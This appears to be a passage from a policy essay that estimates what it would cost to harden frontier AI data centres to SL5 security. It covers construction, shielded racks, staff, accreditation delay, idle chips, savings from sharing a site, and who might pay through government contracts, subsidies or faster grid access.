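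**Guards and cleared staff** would be a small part of the yearly cost. Thiergart and colleagues apply the SCIF rule that guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes where staff leave sensitive material out in the room, so a remote campus would need its own guard force. If a site had 100 extra posts for guards, escorts and technicians, and needed five people to cover each one around the clock, it would employ 500 more people. At an assumed $200,000 each, they would cost $100 million a year, a little over 1 percent of Epoch AI's yearly total. Finding enough of these people would probably be harder than paying them. According to Plante Moran, even the construction workers on a SCIF must be US citizens, which narrows the choice of contractors.

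**Separate software operations** need a team to review, import and maintain everything that an ordinary region would download. A team of 200 to 500 engineers at $500,000 each would cost $100 million to $250 million a year, whether the site had one cluster or four. GovCloud's list prices are a weak guide to this cost because GovCloud is connected to the internet and large customers negotiate discounts.

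If a new generation of chips reaches a classified site late, the delay could cost much more than the staff, because each chip has fewer useful years there. Epoch AI puts the yearly cost at about $7 billion if the computing equipment lasts seven years and $13 billion if it lasts three, so each lost year raises the yearly cost by about $1.5 billion on average. Older chips also use more power for the same training run.

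Idle capacity matters because the owner pays for chips whether or not anyone uses them. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of capacity costs $7.9 billion a year, excluding electricity. A public cloud can rent out spare chips to almost anyone, while a classified region can offer them only to approved customers. If a fifth of the chips stood idle, each useful hour would cost 25 percent more than at full use.

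*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that opening a year late would cost an illustrative 100 MW American data centre more than $500 million over its life, or more than 5 percent of its total value. For a gigawatt site, that scales to more than $5 billion. At that rate, the known accreditation times of three to 18 months would cost $1.3 billion to $7.5 billion if the site were otherwise ready before accreditation began. The cost would be higher if the chips had already arrived, since a year's wait would waste the $7.9 billion.

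| Part of the extra cost | Rough cost for one gigawatt | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Accredited construction | $1.7–4 billion | SCIF prices, assumed floor area |
| Shielded racks | $0.8–3.8 billion | Assumed price per rack |
| Guards and cleared staff | $0.1 billion a year | Assumed numbers and pay |
| Software operations | $0.1–0.25 billion a year | Assumed numbers and pay |
| Slower hardware refresh | $1.5 billion a year for each year lost | Epoch AI's model |
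| A tenth of the chips idle | $0.8 billion a year | Epoch AI's model |
| Accreditation delay of 3–18 months | $1.3–7.5 billion | Phillips-Robins and colleagues, scaled up |

The last three rows overlap, because a site that opens late also has idle, ageing chips, so adding up the table would count some losses twice. The table also leaves out the cost of trusted components. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), by Gladstone AI, says that SL5 would in practice require parts made in the United States or trusted enough for extremely classified work. Many parts of today's clusters come from China. New factories for transformers and server controllers could cost a great deal, and one data centre could not reasonably pay for them.

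### Published estimates for SL4 and SL5

An expert quoted by Gladstone AI thought that reaching SL4 would take at least 1.5 to 2 years and a "massive investment", but did not give a figure. The same expert said that SL5 would almost certainly need entirely new buildings.

Nevo expects full-scale SL5 facilities to cost tens of billions, but an ordinary one-gigawatt data centre already costs that much. Security could account for very little of the total, so the estimate is little help in working out what security costs.

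Small prototypes would produce better cost estimates. Gladstone AI suggests starting with a single chip or a group of eight on a simulated network, then attacking it, fixing the faults and building a larger version. A few shielded racks with real cooling would probably establish the price per rack within months, at a tiny fraction of the cost of a full site.

### Three possible premiums

Until then, it makes sense to try several premiums. The table applies each to the base price of $38 billion a gigawatt and to Epoch AI's yearly cost figure of $8.5 billion.

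| Security premium | Extra for 1 GW | Total for 1 GW | Extra for 250 MW | Extra per year for 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $3.8 billion | $42.3 billion | $1.0 billion | $0.9 billion |
| 25% | $9.6 billion | $48.1 billion | $2.4 billion | $2.1 billion |
| 50% | $19.2 billion | $57.7 billion | $4.8 billion | $4.3 billion |

The low estimates for construction, racks and a three-month delay add up to $3.8 billion, so a premium of about 10 percent is the lowest a host could hope for at SL5. The high estimates add up to about $15 billion, or 40 percent, not counting staff or idle chips. A careful host might keep the premium between 10 and 25 percent. A premium of 50 percent would be more likely if accreditation ran late or the site stood partly empty, both of which the host can influence.

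These premiums don't include the value of researchers' lost time, which could be the largest cost if a developer moved all of its work inside.

### What sharing saves

The saving from splitting fixed costs, which include the software team, can now be put in rough dollar terms. For n developers sharing a site:

cost of security per developer = fixed cost / n + premium × capacity used

If security has a fixed cost of $2 billion and a premium of 10 percent, or $3.8 billion per gigawatt, a developer using one gigawatt alone would pay $5.8 billion for it. If four developers shared the site and each used a gigawatt, each would pay $4.3 billion, because sharing would cut each one's fixed cost to $0.5 billion but leave the premium unchanged.

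The $1.5 billion saved is about a quarter of the security bill, but it is small next to the price of the data centre.

| Capacity each developer uses | Security cost alone | Security cost shared by four | Saving as a share of the whole bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | $2.4 billion | $0.9 billion | 24% |
| 250 MW | $3.0 billion | $1.5 billion | 12% |
| 1 GW | $5.8 billion | $4.3 billion | 3% |

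Sharing is therefore most valuable for small sites, such as a pilot or a building that holds only the finished weights. Rivals with a gigawatt each would take on each other's security risks to save about 3 percent. If the fixed cost were $10 billion instead of $2 billion, the saving would be 14 percent, so the case for sharing large sites depends heavily on the fixed cost, which nobody has measured.

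Sharing also adds costs, such as the separate halls and escorts that rivals would want. If these costs exceeded $1.5 billion per developer, the saving would disappear.

Saving time might be a better reason to share. AWS says a contractor can take over three years to build and connect its own classified facility, but one using Westway's existing rooms can start within weeks. AWS has an interest in this comparison because it sells the service, and the rooms are tiny compared with a training site. But if joining an accredited site spared a developer even six months of delay on a gigawatt, that would be worth about $2.5 billion, more than it would save by splitting the fixed cost.

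### Why developers would not volunteer

At $8.5 billion a year, an 83-day training run on one gigawatt costs about $1.9 billion, and a 10 percent premium adds about $190 million. If a theft cost the developer as much as the whole run, the premium would be worth paying if it cut the chance of theft by more than ten percentage points. But the developer could still sell its model after a theft, so its own loss would usually be smaller, and the premium would have to cut the risk by more to be worth paying.

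The risk of sabotage gives a developer a stronger reason to pay. Gladstone AI reports that former special forces operators found a way to disable a $2 billion data centre for at least six months with an attack costing less than $30,000. At a one-gigawatt site, six months of idle chips and buildings would cost about $4 billion. But one of the operators said that simple, cheap additions would block the least expensive versions of the attack, and a company could buy those without paying for SL5.

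### Who could pay

As an **anchor customer**, the government would promise to rent a large share of a site for several years, so that the provider could borrow against the contract. Renting 250 MW would cost about $2.1 billion a year at Epoch AI's commercial rate, before any security premium. That is roughly twice what the Defense Department had legally committed under JWCC in almost four years. Congress would have to appropriate new money, and the agencies would expect to use the machines for their own work.

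Government ownership, which Nevo proposes, would keep the site open if a developer failed or moved out. But the government would have to pay the full base price of $38 billion or more a gigawatt to get hardening that costs perhaps $4 billion to $10 billion.

A subsidy could cover only the extra cost of hardening. If that premium were 25 percent, four developers using 250 MW each would need $9.6 billion in total, about a quarter of the price of owning the gigawatt. Claims would be hard to check, because a provider could describe better cooling or a new fence as security. Paying a fixed sum for each megawatt that passed inspection would avoid this problem, provided the inspectors were strict.

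The government could also offer something other than money. IFP (2026) proposed giving data centres a faster connection to the electricity grid if they accept binding security controls and agree to cut their power use when the grid is short of power. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that opening a gigawatt site a year earlier would be worth more than $5 billion, which is more than a 10 percent security premium.

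IFP's proposed controls cover systems that could disturb the grid, such as load management software, but not model weights. An agency could ask for more protection in return for the faster connection, but SL5 construction might use up the year the developer had gained. Cutting power at busy times would be cheap by comparison. If the whole site stopped for 1 percent of the year, the idle chips and buildings would cost about $80 million. Other customers might also bear some of the burden by falling further back in the queue for a connection.

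In her talk *Security*, Thiergart suggested offering cheaper power, or exemptions from building regulations, to companies that reach a given security level. The exemptions look more promising, because a 25 percent discount on electricity would save a one-gigawatt site about $150 million a year, less than a fifth of the yearly cost of a 10 percent premium. Phillips-Robins and colleagues similarly found that getting power quickly matters more than energy prices or tax incentives. The speaker in *Compute in America*, a talk hosted by FAR.AI, argued that the threat of lawsuits prolongs permitting and makes investors uncertain. Her group proposes a "special compute zone" to address what she called a market failure in secure data centres.

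The simplest way to pay for hardened capacity would be to charge tenants more. A developer renting 250 MW at a 25 percent premium would pay about $530 million a year more than at an ordinary site. A company with a large training budget could afford that, and would probably accept it if a law or government contracts held its rivals to the same standard.

**The provider** could pay, building at its own risk and looking for customers later. Amazon seems to be doing something like this with its government expansion, though it may have private commitments from agencies. The biggest American technology companies will spend some $670 billion this year, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. A 10 percent premium for hardening a gigawatt of capacity would be about 0.6 percent of that, and a 50 percent premium would be under 3 percent.

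If no frontier developer came, a private site built to SL5 standards could still serve ordinary customers, and the provider would lose only what it had spent on extra security. An accredited region could sit empty, because uncleared customers can't use it. Copying the standards would therefore be less risky for the provider than building a classified region, unless an agency promised to rent the space.

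### Whether the cost would be acceptable

Premise 6 is plausible on cost if a developer isolates only its final runs and finished weights. A premium of 10 to 25 percent on a few hundred megawatts is small compared with what the industry already spends, and sharing the capacity would lower the premium further at that size. The estimate could easily be wrong, because it relies on assumed floor areas, rack prices and staff numbers, and none of the sites it describes exists.

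The premise is weaker on delay, since a late opening could cost more than all the extra construction. It is weaker still on who pays, because a developer acting alone has little reason to pay for protection against attacks by states, and the government's current cloud contracts are too small to cover the cost. The most promising arrangement is probably a common security requirement for all the leading developers, with faster access to power and faster permits in return. Developers would then pay most of the extra cost, and the government would pay for the parts that only it can provide, such as vetting, inspections and warnings about foreign spies.
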